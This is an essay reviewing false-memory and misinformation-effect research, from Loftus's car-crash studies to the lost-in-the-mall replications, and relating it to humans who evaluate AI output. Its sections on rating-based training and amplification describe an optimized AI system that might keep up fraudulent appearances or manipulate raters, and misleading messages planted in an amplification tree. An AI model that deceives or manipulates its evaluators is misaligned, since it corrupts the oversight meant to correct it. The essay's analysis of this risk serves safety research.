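# False memories and beliefs implanted by suggestion and doctored evidence, and what the rates imply for human evaluators of AI

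## False memories, false beliefs and the human evaluator

A false memory is the experience of remembering an event, or a detail of one, that did not happen. Psychologists study false memories by giving people wrong information about something in their past and then asking what they remember. Some experiments concern small details of a scene the person watched earlier the same day, while others concern whole events from childhood. Scoboria, Wade and colleagues (2016), in *A Mega-analysis of Memory Reports from Eight Peer-reviewed False Memory Implantation Studies*, trace the childhood research to the concern that suggestive techniques in therapy might lead adults to "remember" events that never took place, especially abuse.

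Companies that build AI systems rely on people to judge what the systems produce. Someone who can form false beliefs about their own childhood can presumably form them about an AI's work too, though how closely the two weaknesses match is an open question.

### Memory as reconstruction

The British psychologist Frederick Bartlett, who studied how people remember stories and drawings, described memory as a process of construction, and most researchers have followed him. Many people instead picture memory as a recording that fades. According to *State-Dependent Memory*, an article on amnesia, people construct memories both when they store them and when they recall them. During an event, they store a representation that leaves things out and adds things they inferred. When they recall the event later, they combine the surviving fragments with general knowledge and expectations about how such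 events usually go, and they can also include things they have since heard about it.

Scoboria, Wade and colleagues cite theories that the ability to recombine pieces of the past helps people solve present problems and anticipate future ones. On this view, memory errors are a side effect of a system that works well for most purposes, and healthy people should expect to make them.

People reconstruct the past from a mix of sources, so they need a way to judge whether a thought or image came from experience, from imagination, or from something they read or heard. Psychologists call this source monitoring. Marcia Johnson, who developed the theory with colleagues, describes it with Karen Mitchell in the encyclopedia article *Source Monitoring*. Its central claim is that a mental image doesn't come with a record of its source, so people infer its origin from features such as how much colour, sound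 and spatial detail it has, and whether it comes with traces of mental effort.

One of their everyday examples is a person who cannot decide whether he took his medication or only thought about taking it. At noon he pictures the bottle, the glass of water and the kitchen counter, but the image could come from this morning, from yesterday, or from imagining at breakfast that he was taking the pill. If the image is sharp, he will probably conclude that he took it. This usually works, because memories of things people perceived tend to have more sensory detail than memories of things they imagined. But the two kinds overlap, and a vividly imagined pill can seem more real than one he swallowed while distracted. If he mistakes the imagined pill for a real one, he makes a source error and misses a dose.

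Most of these judgements are quick. People check more slowly when a mistake would have consequences for them. For example, someone who "remembers" Frank talking at a party may recall that Frank was out of town that week and reject the memory. Johnson and Mitchell note that errors become more common when people divide their attention, have little time, apply a lax standard, or face two sources that resemble each other. They also stress that accurate and inaccurate judgements come from the same mechanism. A source error therefore need not feel different from a correct judgement.

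A suggestion can become a memory when a person hears a false story about themselves and pictures the scene while trying to recall it. Some days later the picture comes back, now familiar and fairly detailed, with nothing to show that they imagined it. Trust makes this easier. Scoboria, Wade and colleagues point out that telling people a family member supplied the story may lead them to lower their standard for treating an image as a real memory.

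### Accepting, believing and remembering

Researchers who mislead someone about the past can get several different results, which are easy to confuse. Suppose Anna went to a family picnic when she was five, and her brother now falsely tells her that the dog at the picnic was brown, when it was black, and that she fell into the pond.

If Anna remembers the picnic and now says that the dog was brown, she has accepted a false detail of a real event. Her answer alone does not show why. She may now picture a brown dog, she may have no clear picture and trust her brother's memory over her own, or she may not want to argue.

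The pond is a whole event that never occurred. Anna might say, "I suppose I must have, if he saw it", and have no image of it at all. That is a false belief: accepting that an event happened without having any experience of remembering it. Or she might come to recall cold water, weeds and her mother shouting, and take these for the past. Only then does she have a false memory of the event. (Scoboria, Wade and colleagues use "false belief" more broadly, for belief in the event whether or not a memory goes with it. The narrower sense keeps the two outcomes apart.)

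People often believe that something happened to them without remembering it. Scoboria, Jackson and colleagues, in *The role of belief in occurrence within autobiographical memory*, use breakfast as an example. One person may remember how the table looked and how the coffee tasted this morning. Another may have no such memory but still be sure of having eaten, because they eat breakfast every day or because somebody told them they did. Nearly everyone believes they were born, and nobody bases that belief on a memory. Some people also have vivid recollections of events they no longer believe in, often because a relative told them the events never happened. Scoboria, Jackson and colleagues therefore treat belief and recollection as two scales on which any event can be high or low, and they argue that different things affect each. How plausible an event is, and who vouches for it, mostly affects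 belief. Recollection depends more on sensory and emotional detail, which a person usually has to build up through repeated attempts to recall or picture the event.

According to most theories, belief comes before memory, because people do not search their minds for a picture of an event they think impossible. A suggestion can therefore make someone believe an event happened without making them remember it, and an experimenter who counts only memories will miss these people.

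Memories are hard to count because saying "I remember" is weak evidence of having one. A participant may say it to be helpful, or because people differ in how they talk about the past. Scoboria, Wade and colleagues compare the phrase with "I confess", which does not prove that a suspect believes he is guilty. Much of the disagreement over how often false memories form arises because researchers differ in what they require beyond those words.

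False beliefs may matter more than false memories for what people do. Scoboria, Jackson and colleagues conclude that belief without recollection is enough to motivate behaviour, and they point to adults who confronted an alleged abuser because they believed that the abuse had happened, although they had no memory of it. The same holds for routine decisions. A manager may sign off a safety report because she believes that someone ran the tests, without picturing the results. If the belief is false, signing is as much a mistake as it would have been had she falsely remembered seeing them.

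### People as judges of AI systems

Developers need a measure of how well a machine-learning system is doing to train it. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where that measure can come from. A program can check who won a game of Go, but no such program exists for most useful tasks, so a person has to supply the measure by demonstrating the task or judging attempts at it.

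In a common form of the judging method, a person reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to fit a model that predicts what people will prefer, then adjust the AI system until its answers score highly with that model. In 2018 Christiano and colleagues described learning from human judgement by trial and error as only beginning to be explored. It has since become a standard stage in making chatbots. People also judge AI output outside training, for instance when a tester reads a system's answers before release or an engineer approves code that an AI system wrote. An evaluator here is any person whose judgement of an AI system's output is used to train, check or approve the system.

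Human evaluators of AI judge the output of an optimizer, which is any process that tries many outputs and keeps those that score best. Training on human ratings is one example, and a marketer who sends out fifty versions of an email and keeps the one that draws the most replies is another. If a misleading answer earns a higher rating than an honest one, selection on ratings will favour the misleading answer, whether or not anyone intended it.

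Christiano and colleagues described this danger themselves. An easily collected measure, such as users' reported satisfaction, may track what people really want quite well until a system optimizes it hard. They warned that the system might then "maintain fraudulent appearances or effectively manipulate users into providing high ratings". Their paper includes no experiment testing this possibility.

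### Splitting a question among many copies

Some tasks are too large for one person to judge. Christiano and colleagues give the example of choosing between two designs for a city's public transport. A reviewer could give a quick opinion, which may be poor, or the city could build one design and wait ten years to see how well it works. Christiano and colleagues proposed a scheme called amplification, in which a person answers a hard question by splitting it into smaller ones and giving those to copies of an AI assistant.

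The transport question shows how the splitting goes:

- At the top, a person has to say which design is better. She asks for separate answers on how useful each design would be, what each would cost, and what might go wrong.
- One level down, the copy that has the cost question splits it again, into construction, maintenance, and costs that do not appear in a budget, such as disruption to the city.
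- At the third level, the copy that has the construction question looks for comparable projects, estimates what they cost, and asks how this one differs.

The answers then go back up, so the construction figure becomes part of the total cost, and the person at the top weighs that cost against usefulness and risk. This involves value judgements, which Christiano and colleagues wanted the AI system to learn from her along with the facts.

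Training happens in rounds. At first the assistant answers at random, so the person in effect works alone, and the assistant learns to copy her simple answers. As the assistant improves, she can use it to answer slightly harder questions, and it learns from those answers too. To save her time, the developers also train a second model to predict how she would split questions and combine answers, and this model does most of the work in her place. The second model can therefore learn to repeat mistakes she makes reliably.

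Christiano and colleagues ran their experiments on five artificial puzzles, such as finding the shortest path through a network, and used a fixed program instead of a person to split up the problems. They acknowledged that these tests "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks". The tests also don't show how a person in the tree would cope with a misleading answer.

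The idealised version of the scheme is older. Paul Christiano posted it in January 2016 and again as *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018). He imagines a man called Hugh who has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if Hugh had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without limit. HCH stands for "humans consulting HCH", so the name is recursive, like the scheme. Christiano offered it as the most precise available definition of a person's "enlightened judgment", and added that it had plenty of problems.

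Readers found some of the problems at once. If every copy passes the question on unchanged, nobody does any work. The commenter Vaniver answered that the scheme can finish if each copy passes on only pieces of the question. For example, a mathematician who cannot prove a conjecture asks for three smaller results that would settle it. Each copy that receives one asks for even smaller results, until somebody can write out a proof.

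Christiano also defined versions that someone could in principle build. In one of them, max-HCH, a learning algorithm optimizes its output to get the highest evaluation from a human, who has help from the same kind of system while judging. He hoped the result would still reflect the human's judgement, at least if the human was "suitably prudent and wise", but said he did not know whether it would.

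### One bad message in the tree

An adversarial input is one chosen to make the person or system reading it fail. A tree of human copies has many places where one could be inserted. Suppose the copy estimating construction costs reads a summary containing the words "as you noted on the previous page, the northern line came in on budget", though he noted no such thing. If he accepts the claim, he will in good faith send a wrong figure to the copy above him, who will see only the answer and no sign of the error.

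Adding more copies does not obviously help. In *universality and security amplification*, Christiano separates failures that happen by chance from failures that a particular message causes every time. He imagines that on one day in a million he might feel an urge to wreck everything. A group can guard against that, since two members will rarely have the urge on the same day. But if a clever argument persuades one copy of him to sabotage the group, it will persuade ten copies who read it, so a larger group is no safer. He defines an "attack" as a sequence of messages that makes an agent stop cooperating. The copy with the false cost figure is still cooperating, so this definition does not cover his case, even though the top of the tree receives a wrong answer.

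Christiano proposes defending against attacks by cutting questions into pieces too simple to contain one. He measures a message's simplicity roughly by how many messages one would have to draw at random before finding it. Memory experiments are relevant to whether this would work, because a researcher's suggestion can be as short as a single question or a short story.

However, these rates measure how many people in a group are misled by one suggestion that a researcher wrote by hand. An evaluator faces the suggestion that misled people most often out of a great many that an optimizer tried. It is unclear how well the rate for the researcher's suggestion predicts the rate for the optimizer's.

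## Experiments that mislead people about something they saw

The simplest way to study suggestion is to show people an event, tell them something wrong about it, and count how many then report it wrongly. The experimenter knows what happened because she chose the film or slides. She can also compare the people she misled with people she did not. The fall in accuracy after misleading information is called the misinformation effect.

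### The three stages

In most of these experiments, people witness an event, receive partly wrong information about it, and then take a memory test. O'Donnell, Chan and colleagues ran an online version with 267 students at Iowa State University in *Experimental and meta-analytic evidence that source variability of misinformation does not increase eyewitness suggestibility* (2023).

1. The students watched 20 minutes of a television drama in which a former security guard tries to rob a bank. They then worked on Sudoku puzzles for 15 minutes.
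2. They read three interviews, supposedly with people who had seen the same episode in an earlier experiment. Twelve details mattered, such as the bank's name, City Central. For each student, the interviews got six of these details wrong ("City Towers") and left the other six out.
3. After a three-minute picture puzzle, the students chose between two answers for each detail, the correct one and the suggested one. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

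The six omitted details give the baseline, the rate of the same error when people receive no misleading input. In the main comparison, students chose correctly for 69% of the omitted details and 51% of the misleading ones. With two options, 51% is no better than guessing.

O'Donnell and colleagues first tested 14 details on 73 other people and dropped two because the suggestion barely worked. This was sensible, since a detail that misleads nobody cannot show whether repetition strengthens the effect. But it means the 18-point fall comes from details chosen partly because they could mislead people.

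Other experimenters have put the misleading information in a leading question, a remark by another witness or, lately, a chatbot's questions.

### Leading questions about car crashes

Loftus and Palmer (1974), in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, showed 45 students seven short films of traffic accidents. After each film the students described the accident and answered questions about it, including one about the cars' speed. Nine students read "About how fast were the cars going when they hit each other?" The other four groups of nine read the same question with another verb in place of "hit".

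| Verb in the question | Average speed estimate (mph) |
|---|---|
| smashed | 40.8 |
| collided | 39.3 |
| bumped | 38.1 |
| hit | 34.0 |
| contacted | 31.8 |

The real speeds made less difference. Four of the films showed staged crashes at known speeds, and the students' average estimate was 37.7 mph for a crash at 20 mph and 36.1 mph for one at 40.

A student who can't decide between 30 and 40 may choose the higher number because of the verb, without any change in memory. Loftus and Palmer therefore ran a second experiment, in which 150 students watched a film with a four-second crash. Fifty were asked about speed with the verb "smashed", fifty with "hit", and fifty were not asked about speed. A week later, without seeing the film again, they answered ten questions, including whether they had seen any broken glass. The film showed none. Sixteen students in the "smashed" group said yes,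 compared with seven in the "hit" group and six in the group not asked about speed.

Besides raising speed estimates, the verb affected reports of glass among students who gave similar estimates. Of those who put the speed at 6 to 10 mph, 27% of the "smashed" group reported glass, compared with 9% of the "hit" group. But cars that smash into each other usually leave glass on the road, so a student could have ticked "yes" by inference, without picturing any glass.

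### Reading a rate against its baseline

Of the 50 students whose speed question contained the verb, 16 (32%) falsely reported glass. So did six of the 50 (12%) who were never asked about speed. The verb therefore accounts for only the difference of 20 percentage points, or about ten people in a group of fifty.

Another measure is the share of people the verb misled out of those it could have misled. Without "smashed", about 44 of the 50 would have answered correctly. Ten out of 44 is 23%, assuming that "smashed" did not also turn any wrong answers into right ones. All of these figures are rough because the groups are small. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups is about 4 to 36 percentage points.

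More recent experiments need the same subtraction. In *Warning before misinformation exposure modulates memory encoding*, 22 people who had no warning chose the suggested wrong answer 52% of the time. They chose the equivalent wrong answer 18% of the time when nobody had suggested it. The suggestion therefore added 34 percentage points, about two-thirds of the raw 52%.

The choice of comparison group matters as well, and one of the best-known experiments in this field shows why.

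### Stop signs and yield signs

Loftus, Miller and Burns (1978), in *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory*, showed people colour slides of a red Datsun that stops at a junction, turns right and knocks down a pedestrian. Half of the viewers saw a stop sign at the junction and half saw a yield sign. They then answered 20 questions, one of which asked some viewers whether another car had passed the Datsun "while it was stopped at the stop sign" and asked others the same question with "yield sign". After 20 minutes of unrelated reading, they looked at pairs of slides and picked the one they remembered seeing from each pair.

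In the first full experiment, with 195 students, 75% of those whose question mentioned the correct sign picked the right slide, compared with 41% of those whose question mentioned the wrong one. This 34-point gap overstates the harm done by the wrong sign, because the first group had just been reminded of the answer. The second experiment added 30 people whose question mentioned no sign.

| Sign mentioned in the question | Chose the correct slide |
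|---|---|
| the correct one | 21 of 30 (70%) |
| none | 19 of 30 (63%) |
| the wrong one | 13 of 30 (43%) |

The fall is 20 points against the proper baseline, or six people out of 30. Groups of that size could differ by six through chance alone. The third experiment, with 648 students, provides better evidence, and misleading information again lowered accuracy compared with no information. In the fifth experiment, which used different material, 80 people saw slides with details such as a pair of skis leaning against a tree, then read a description that could mention a shovel instead. The description was supposedly by someone who had looked for longer. People chose correctly 55.3% of the time when the description was wrong and 70.8% when it left the detail out.

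### Whether the memory itself changed

Loftus and colleagues recognized that people might remember the stop sign but pick the yield sign to please the experimenter. In the second experiment, they told participants afterwards that the questionnaire might have mentioned a sign, and asked which sign they had seen and which they had read about. Of the 17 misled people who had picked the wrong slide, only two (12%) answered both questions correctly. It seems that few of the others had knowingly picked the wrong slide. But someone answering at random would get both questions right one time in six (17%), so the result also fits people who had no idea which sign they had seen.

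In 1985 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza argued that the final test was the problem, because it always offered the suggested item as one of the two options. For example, suppose 100 people see a can of Coke in a film. Forty remember it, and the other sixty never noticed it or have forgotten it.

- If nobody misleads them and they must choose between Coke and 7-Up, the 40 choose Coke and half of the other 60 guess it. Seventy are right.
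- Now suppose they all read an account that mentions a can of 7-Up. Of the 60 with no memory of the can, 30 recall reading "7-Up" and pick it, and the other 30 guess, so 15 are right. Of the 40 who remember the Coke, ten decide that the written account must know better. Only 45 are right.

Accuracy has dropped by 25 points, yet nobody has forgotten the Coke. To test for lost memories, McCloskey and Zaragoza replaced the suggested item with a new one, such as Sunkist, so people chose between that and Coke. In the invented example, the ten who deferred to the account can no longer choose 7-Up, so they pick Coke, and the 60 with no memory of the Coke guess. Seventy people are right, the same as without the misleading account. If the account had erased the memory for 20 of the 40 people who had it, only 60 would be right.

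When McCloskey and Zaragoza ran this test, misled people did about as well as people who had received no misleading information. That points to guessing and compliance rather than to the suggestion erasing or overwriting people's memory of what they saw. Guessing is plausible because many people may never have noticed the sign. Loftus and colleagues had earlier asked 90 people to fill in a diagram of the junction straight after the slides, and only 45% drew or named the correct sign. Slightly more than half did when the diagram included a car to draw attention to the junction. Some of the others may have noticed the sign and left it out, but those who hadn't noticed it had no memory of it for a suggestion to alter.

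Loftus pointed out in reply that she had recognised these possibilities in 1978. She and her colleagues had also written then that they could not tell from their data whether new information alters the old memory or competes with it. Later experiments suggest some competition, because misled people who took McCloskey and Zaragoza's version of the test were as accurate as others but slower to answer, whichever option they chose.

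Their test can show that the original memory survived, but not whether people formed a new one. Suppose a woman never noticed the can and now feels sure that she saw a 7-Up. Asked to choose between Coke and Sunkist, she guesses, and she will be right as often as anyone else who never noticed the can. The test misses her false memory because 7-Up is not one of the choices.

A source-monitoring test, in which people report where a detail came from, is better suited to that question. Someone who knows she only read about the 7-Up can say so, without having to choose between pleasing the experimenter and telling the truth. Karen Mitchell and Zaragoza used such a test in 1996. They showed people a police training film of a burglary and a car chase, then asked questions that included false details, such as a gun the thief never had. As O'Donnell and colleagues describe the results, people wrongly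 attributed suggested details to the film, and did so more often after three exposures to a suggestion than after one. So some people do come to think they saw what they only read about, even if the suggestion leaves their original memory intact.

In *The misinformation effect*, Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues (2026), including Loftus, repeated the third of the 1978 experiments online. Participants watched a car accident made in the video game Grand Theft Auto and later read statements from other supposed witnesses. Misled participants again reported the correct sign less often than controls. The team then gave participants four options instead of two and had them bet points according to their confidence, so that saying what the experimenter seemed to want could lose them points. The effect shrank but remained, and the team concludes that compliance explains only part of it.

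They also reversed the order, so that people received the misleading information before they saw the accident. The effect disappeared, which fits theories in which later information overwrites or blocks earlier information. If misled people reported the suggested sign only because it came to mind more easily, the order should not have mattered much. Wiechert and colleagues are cautious, since the reversed order may itself have caused the result.

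Whether the right answer can be recovered depends on which of the competing explanations is correct. A person who deferred to a written account still remembers the right answer and might give it if asked differently, but someone who never noticed the detail has no memory of it to recover.

### What makes the effect larger or smaller

The largest pooled analysis is *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us*, a preprint that combines 480 studies from 1975 to 2025 with a total of 59,079 participants. On average, misleading information lowered accuracy by 0.735 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average misled person scores lower than about 77% of people in the comparison groups. An earlier version, with studies up to 2022, gave 0.659 with a much wider margin of error.

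The effects vary widely. About 92% of the variation between results reflects real differences between experiments and conditions rather than chance. If the true effects follow a bell curve, the preprint's figures imply that around one comparison in five has an effect of zero or less, and that one in twenty has an effect above 2.1 standard deviations, nearly three times the average. The average is therefore a poor guide to how strongly the most effective suggestions mislead people.

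Timing explains some of the differences. In the third of their 1978 experiments, Loftus and colleagues gave some people the questionnaire straight after the slides and others just before the test, which came 20 minutes to a week after the slides. When the misleading question came straight after the slides, 46% of people picked the correct sign. When it came just before the test, only 31.5% did, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Many remembered little about the sign by then, since people who had read nothing about a sign were down to guessing within two days. Loftus, Sutton and colleagues (2025), in *The history of an idea*, explain such results by discrepancy detection, the idea that people reject a suggestion when they notice that it conflicts with what they remember. A faded memory makes the conflict harder to notice. A person who reads an AI system's own summary of a long piece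 of work just before rating it may be in a similar position.

Delay can also make the effect disappear. In *The detrimental effects of delay on the endorsement of misleading details*, an experiment with 46 people, those tested immediately accepted 53% of suggested false details and 13% of false details that nobody had suggested. Those tested later accepted 33% and 28%, a difference that chance could explain. The suggestion had lost much of its influence, and people accepted more of the unsuggested details because they had forgotten what they saw.

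In the pooled analysis, the effect is also larger where the comparison group is more accurate. This looks odd at first, because weak memories ought to be easier to distort. Part of the reason may be that people who are already guessing have less accuracy to lose.

Repeating a misleading suggestion can strengthen its effect, though it did not in every comparison. Students in O'Donnell and colleagues' study chose correctly 56% of the time after reading the wrong details once in witness transcripts, and 46% of the time after reading them three times. When the researchers replaced the transcripts with videos of actresses playing the witnesses, accuracy fell from 61% after one exposure to 54% after three. In another comparison using the videos, the single exposures were spread across all three interviews, and repetition made no reliable difference.

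People often take up a false detail from someone they believe saw the same event. Some experiments found that several such witnesses had more influence than one, but each extra witness also repeated the detail. O'Donnell and colleagues separated the number of witnesses from the amount of repetition by having either one witness or three make the same total number of wrong statements. Students were right 49% of the time with one witness and 52% with three, a difference well within chance. The videos, in which the witnesses looked and sounded different, gave the same result. People seem to respond to how familiar a claim has become and largely ignore how many people made it.

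O'Donnell and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people were more likely to accept misinformation from a credible source than from a less credible one. An obvious error in a text, however, does not guarantee that readers will distrust the rest. In a 1979 experiment by Loftus, people rejected a blatantly false statement and then seemed to resist other suggestions too. O'Donnell and Chan (2025) repeated that experiment under a preregistered plan in *Does blatantly contradictory information reduce the misinformation effect?*, and neither finding held up. Loftus (2025) acknowledges this in *Misinformation are people susceptible to blatant error?*

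It is also hard to predict who will resist misinformation. Loftus, Sutton and colleagues report that young children and older adults are more susceptible and people who score higher on intelligence tests are less so. But people with highly superior autobiographical memory, who can recall their own past in unusual detail, accepted misinformation as often as anyone else. Resisting one kind of suggestion is also a poor predictor of resisting another, since people who accepted a suggested detail in a video were not especially likely to make mistakes in other false-memory tasks.

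People's confidence is not a reliable guide to these errors either. In O'Donnell and colleagues' first experiment, students who were more confident about an omitted detail were more often right about it. For the misleading details, they were right about half of the time whether they were very confident or not confident at all. With the videos, only the highest confidence rating went with clearly better accuracy. The 22 people in the warning experiment were more confident on average about details on which they had received misleading information (3.32) than about those on which they had received none (2.84). An organisation that asks its reviewers to flag only the answers they feel unsure of would miss many such errors.

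### From details to whole events

The design is good at measuring small shifts in what people report, because the experimenter knows the truth, has a baseline and can repeat the procedure with thousands of people. The shifts also concern minor details. Nobody in the 1978 experiments came to believe in an accident they had not watched. Loftus and colleagues called the traffic sign a peripheral detail, and people saw each slide for about three seconds.

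These experiments could not have made anyone believe in an entire event that never happened. Every participant had seen a crash or a robbery, so the suggestion only had to add or replace one part of a true memory. A forced choice between two slides also doesn't require participants to describe anything, and someone with no mental image of the sign can still pick one. To test whether suggestion can create a memory of an entire event, an experimenter has to suggest one that never happened and then listen to what people say about it.

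## Experiments that suggest a whole event through stories and interviews

In an implantation study, experimenters suggest to a participant a whole event from their past that never happened, usually over several sessions. If the event is from childhood, the experimenters need someone who can confirm that it never happened. In the early 1990s, Loftus therefore recruited each participant together with a relative who knew their childhood well, which led to the best-known implantation study.

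### The family-informant procedure

Loftus and Pickrell (1995), in *The Formation of False Memories*, described a procedure that many later researchers have adapted.

1. A relative describes three real events from when the participant was between four and six, leaving out traumatic events and stories the family often retells. The relative also confirms that the participant did not get lost in a mall at about that age, and says where the family shopped and who usually went along.
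2. The researchers use the shopping details to write a fourth story, in which the child gets lost, cries, meets an elderly woman who helps, and finds the family again.
3. The participant receives a booklet with all four stories, supposedly all from the relative. The false one always comes third. Under each story the participant writes what they remember, or writes that they do not remember it.
4. One or two weeks later, an interviewer goes through the four events, offers a few details of each as reminders, and presses in a friendly way for more. A second interview follows after another week or two.
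5. At the end comes debriefing, when the researchers tell participants what was false and why they deceived them. They also ask participants to guess which story was the invented one.

The false story for one 20-year-old woman was set in a K-Mart in Bremerton, Washington, where she had gone with her mother and two relatives. In it, she ran ahead to be first in line for a blueberry ice drink, lost her way, and was crying to an elderly Chinese woman when one of the relatives found her. Most of this was plausible, since the family did shop there.

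The relative confirms to the researchers that the event never happened, but without knowing it also makes the false story more believable, because the participant thinks the story came from the relative. *Is It Time to Leave the Shopping Mall Behind?* (Szojka, Block and La Rooy, 2025) criticizes the use of these experiments in court cases about child abuse and lists other features that make participants more likely to accept the false story. The researchers supply a complete outline, so the participant only has to fill in details. The true stories make the false one look genuine. The answer has no consequences, so people have no reason to suspect a parent of misleading them. The participant also has to search for the memory on three separate occasions.

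### Loftus and Pickrell's 24 participants

Loftus first tried suggesting a whole event to a few individuals. One was Chris, a 14-year-old who wrote about four childhood events every day for five days. One of the events, getting lost in a mall in Spokane, was a false story that his older brother had helped invent. Chris came to remember that the man who rescued him wore a blue flannel shirt and glasses and was going bald. A few weeks later, he rated the clarity of each memory on a scale from 1 to 11 and gave the false one an 8, higher than two of the three real ones. When he learned that one of the four was false, he guessed that it was one of the real ones.

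The main study had 24 participants aged 18 to 53, 21 of them women. In the booklet, seven claimed to remember getting lost, fully or in part. One changed her mind in the first interview, leaving six (25%), and the number was the same in the second. The participants remembered something about 49 of their 72 true events (68%).

The false memories were less clear than the true ones. In Loftus and Pickrell's study, five of the six people with false memories rated their clarity. They gave the false event an average of 2.8 out of 10 in the first interview and 3.6 in the second, and their true events 6.3 both times. At debriefing, 19 of the 24 participants correctly picked the mall story as the invented one, though some may have worked this out by elimination. One woman, who had described the lady who helped her, reasoned that the other three events had certainly happened, "so it had to be that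 mall one", and then kept describing what she remembered of the dressing rooms.

Six people out of 24 gives only a rough estimate of the rate, with a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 47%. Loftus and Pickrell also counted speculation about how and when the event might have happened as a partial memory, and they did not report how many of the six memories were full. Seven people had already claimed the memory in the booklet, before anybody interviewed them, so the interviews did not add anyone. Loftus and Pickrell made no claim about the percentage of people who could be misled. They offered the study as an "existence proof", meaning evidence that a false memory of this kind can be implanted at all, and a handful of people is enough to show that.

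Later writers still often cited the 25% figure, and the study has come up in court cases and in most introductory psychology textbooks, so it needed a larger and more careful replication.

### The replication in Ireland

In *Lost in the Mall Again*, Murphy, Dawson and colleagues (2023) ran that replication with 123 participants at two Irish universities, following a preregistered plan. They used online booklets and video interviews because pandemic rules prevented meeting in person. The interviewer never knew the participant or the relative beforehand.

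The researchers excluded 63 of the 186 people who started the study, about a third, because a relative thought they might have got lost in a shopping centre as a child. The "false" event was therefore an ordinary one, and some of the remaining 123 may have got lost too, on an occasion the relative had forgotten or never heard about. Murphy and colleagues looked for such people and found three who remembered the event from the booklet stage onwards and still said they remembered it after learning that the researchers had made it up. Leaving them out lowers the final rate from 35% to 33%. But the check would miss anyone whose real memory of getting lost came back only during the interviews.

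Two trained judges read each transcript and put it into one of three categories:

- A full memory meant that the participant substantially remembered the event, even if some minor details were missing.
- A partial memory needed at least some element of remembering, however small. One person wrote of remembering only vaguely that the elderly lady was nice, and the relief of seeing their mother again.
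- No memory covered people who speculated without remembering, such as one who wrote, "I would imagine that I would have been really upset".

This was stricter than the original coding because speculation alone no longer counted. A third judge settled disagreements. The coded rate is the share of participants the judges classified as having a full or partial false memory.

| Stage | Full memories | Partial memories | Coded rate |
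|---|---|---|---|
| Booklet | 2 | 16 | 15% |
| First interview | 5 | 19 | 19% |
| Second interview | 10 | 33 | 35% |

The rise from 15% to 35% did not occur in the original study. Murphy and colleagues suggest that their interviewers caused the rise by encouraging people who remembered nothing to imagine and speculate. Prompts included "Think about it a bit more, it might come back to you". One participant who had remembered nothing at the first interview described a memory at the second of running down a flight of stairs into a clothes shop and meeting an old woman with grey hair and a navy skirt. The participant remarked that it was weird to remember the skirt.

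Reports of the true events also rose, from 75% in the booklet to 87% in the second interview. Some of that increase must be real recall, since thinking about an event for several weeks brings memories back. Participants may also have lowered their standard for calling something a memory, which would raise the rate for false events too. The experiment cannot separate these two effects because everyone interviewed had also been given the false story.

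Most of the 43 false memories were partial. Only ten people (8%) had a full one, so the 35% depends heavily on where the judges drew the line between a partial memory and none. The judges often disagreed about such lines, mostly between neighbouring categories. Their agreement was 0.60 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and Szojka and colleagues note that researchers generally want 0.7 or 0.8. In a 2024 re-analysis of the same transcripts, Bernice Andrews and Chris Brewin counted core details, left out people with possibly real experiences, and arrived at 4%.

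### What the participants said about their own memories

At the end of the second interview, and before any debriefing, the interviewer simply asked participants whether they remembered each event. Anyone who said no then had to say whether they believed that it had happened. For the false event:

- 14% said they remembered it. This is the self-reported rate, the share of participants who themselves say that they remember the false event.
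- Another 52% said that they did not remember it but believed that it had happened.
- The remaining 34% neither remembered nor believed it.

The judges coded 43 people as having a false memory, but only 17 people said they remembered the event. So at least 26 people had a false memory according to the judges but did not say they remembered it. The judges may have mistaken vague talk for remembering, and the participants may have wanted more than a few blurred images before answering yes to a blunt question. The participants also applied a tougher standard than the judges to their true events, saying yes 75% of the time compared with a coded rate of 87%, but the gap was much wider for the false event.

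In the booklet, the judges found a memory of the false event in 18 people, eight of whom said at the end of the study that they remembered it. Of the other 105, nine (about 9%) said after two interviews over several weeks that they remembered getting lost. Nearly half of the people who ended up claiming the memory had therefore already reported one after reading a single paragraph. The interviews changed the judges' assessments far more than they changed what participants themselves called a memory.

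They had more success with belief than with memory. About 64 people finished the study believing in the event without remembering it, and at least 54 of them must have been among the 105 who had no memory of it at the start. It is hard to call this a failure of judgement, since someone whose mother reports a shopping trip from 20 years ago has good reason to believe her. The study also has no baseline for belief, and many people who had never read the story would probably say they must have got lost in a shop at some point.

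Participants who believed the false event were not very confident in it. Interviewers asked how willing they would be to testify in court that each event had happened, on a scale from 1 to 10. People coded as having a false memory averaged 3.5 for the false event and 6.7 for their true events. Those who themselves said they remembered the false event averaged 5.3 for it and 7.2 for their true events. Although lower, 5.3 is still far from refusing to testify. When the researchers revealed that one of the four stories was false, 85% of all participants correctly identified it. As in 1995, this does not show that they had doubted it all along, because many of the true events were favourite family stories that participants could easily rule out.

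### How the accounts looked to strangers

Murphy and colleagues also tested whether other people would find the false memories convincing. They recruited 1,006 Irish adults online as mock jurors. Each juror read one person's account of a true event and another person's account of getting lost, both taken from the second interviews, without being warned that any of the accounts might be false. The jurors judged whether each event really happened and whether the speaker remembered it.

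| What the participant had said about the false event | Jurors who thought it happened | Jurors who thought the participant remembered it |
|---|---|---|
| "I remember it" | 70% | 70% |
| "I don't remember it, but I believe it happened" | 60% | 34% |
| Neither | 58% | 35% |

Jurors were fairly good at noticing who claimed to remember the event, but this had little effect on whether they believed it had happened. More than half accepted it even when the person describing it neither remembered nor believed it. One likely reason is that the transcripts included the interviewer's questions. An interviewer who opens with "this was the time that you got lost" tells both the participant and the juror that it happened.

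Jurors thought the speaker was remembering in 39% of the 111 accounts of the false event. Judges thought so in 32%, and the participants themselves in 12%. So observers saw remembering more often than the speakers did, and the less-trained observers saw it most often. This should worry anyone who approves work by reading someone else's account of having checked it.

However, Murphy and colleagues report only the jurors' answers about the false event, which is a serious gap because we can't tell whether jurors believed the true accounts any more often. Szojka and colleagues add that real jurors hear lawyers challenge witnesses and receive instructions on how to weigh testimony. The participants here had neither, and they read only a short transcript that they had no reason to suspect.

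### Stories that people find harder to believe

Getting lost in a shop is a mild and common misfortune. In *Planting False Childhood Memories*, Pezdek, Finger and Hodge (1997) asked whether people would accept a less likely story. They hypothesized that people are more likely to accept a suggested event the more plausible it is and the more they already know about how such events go.

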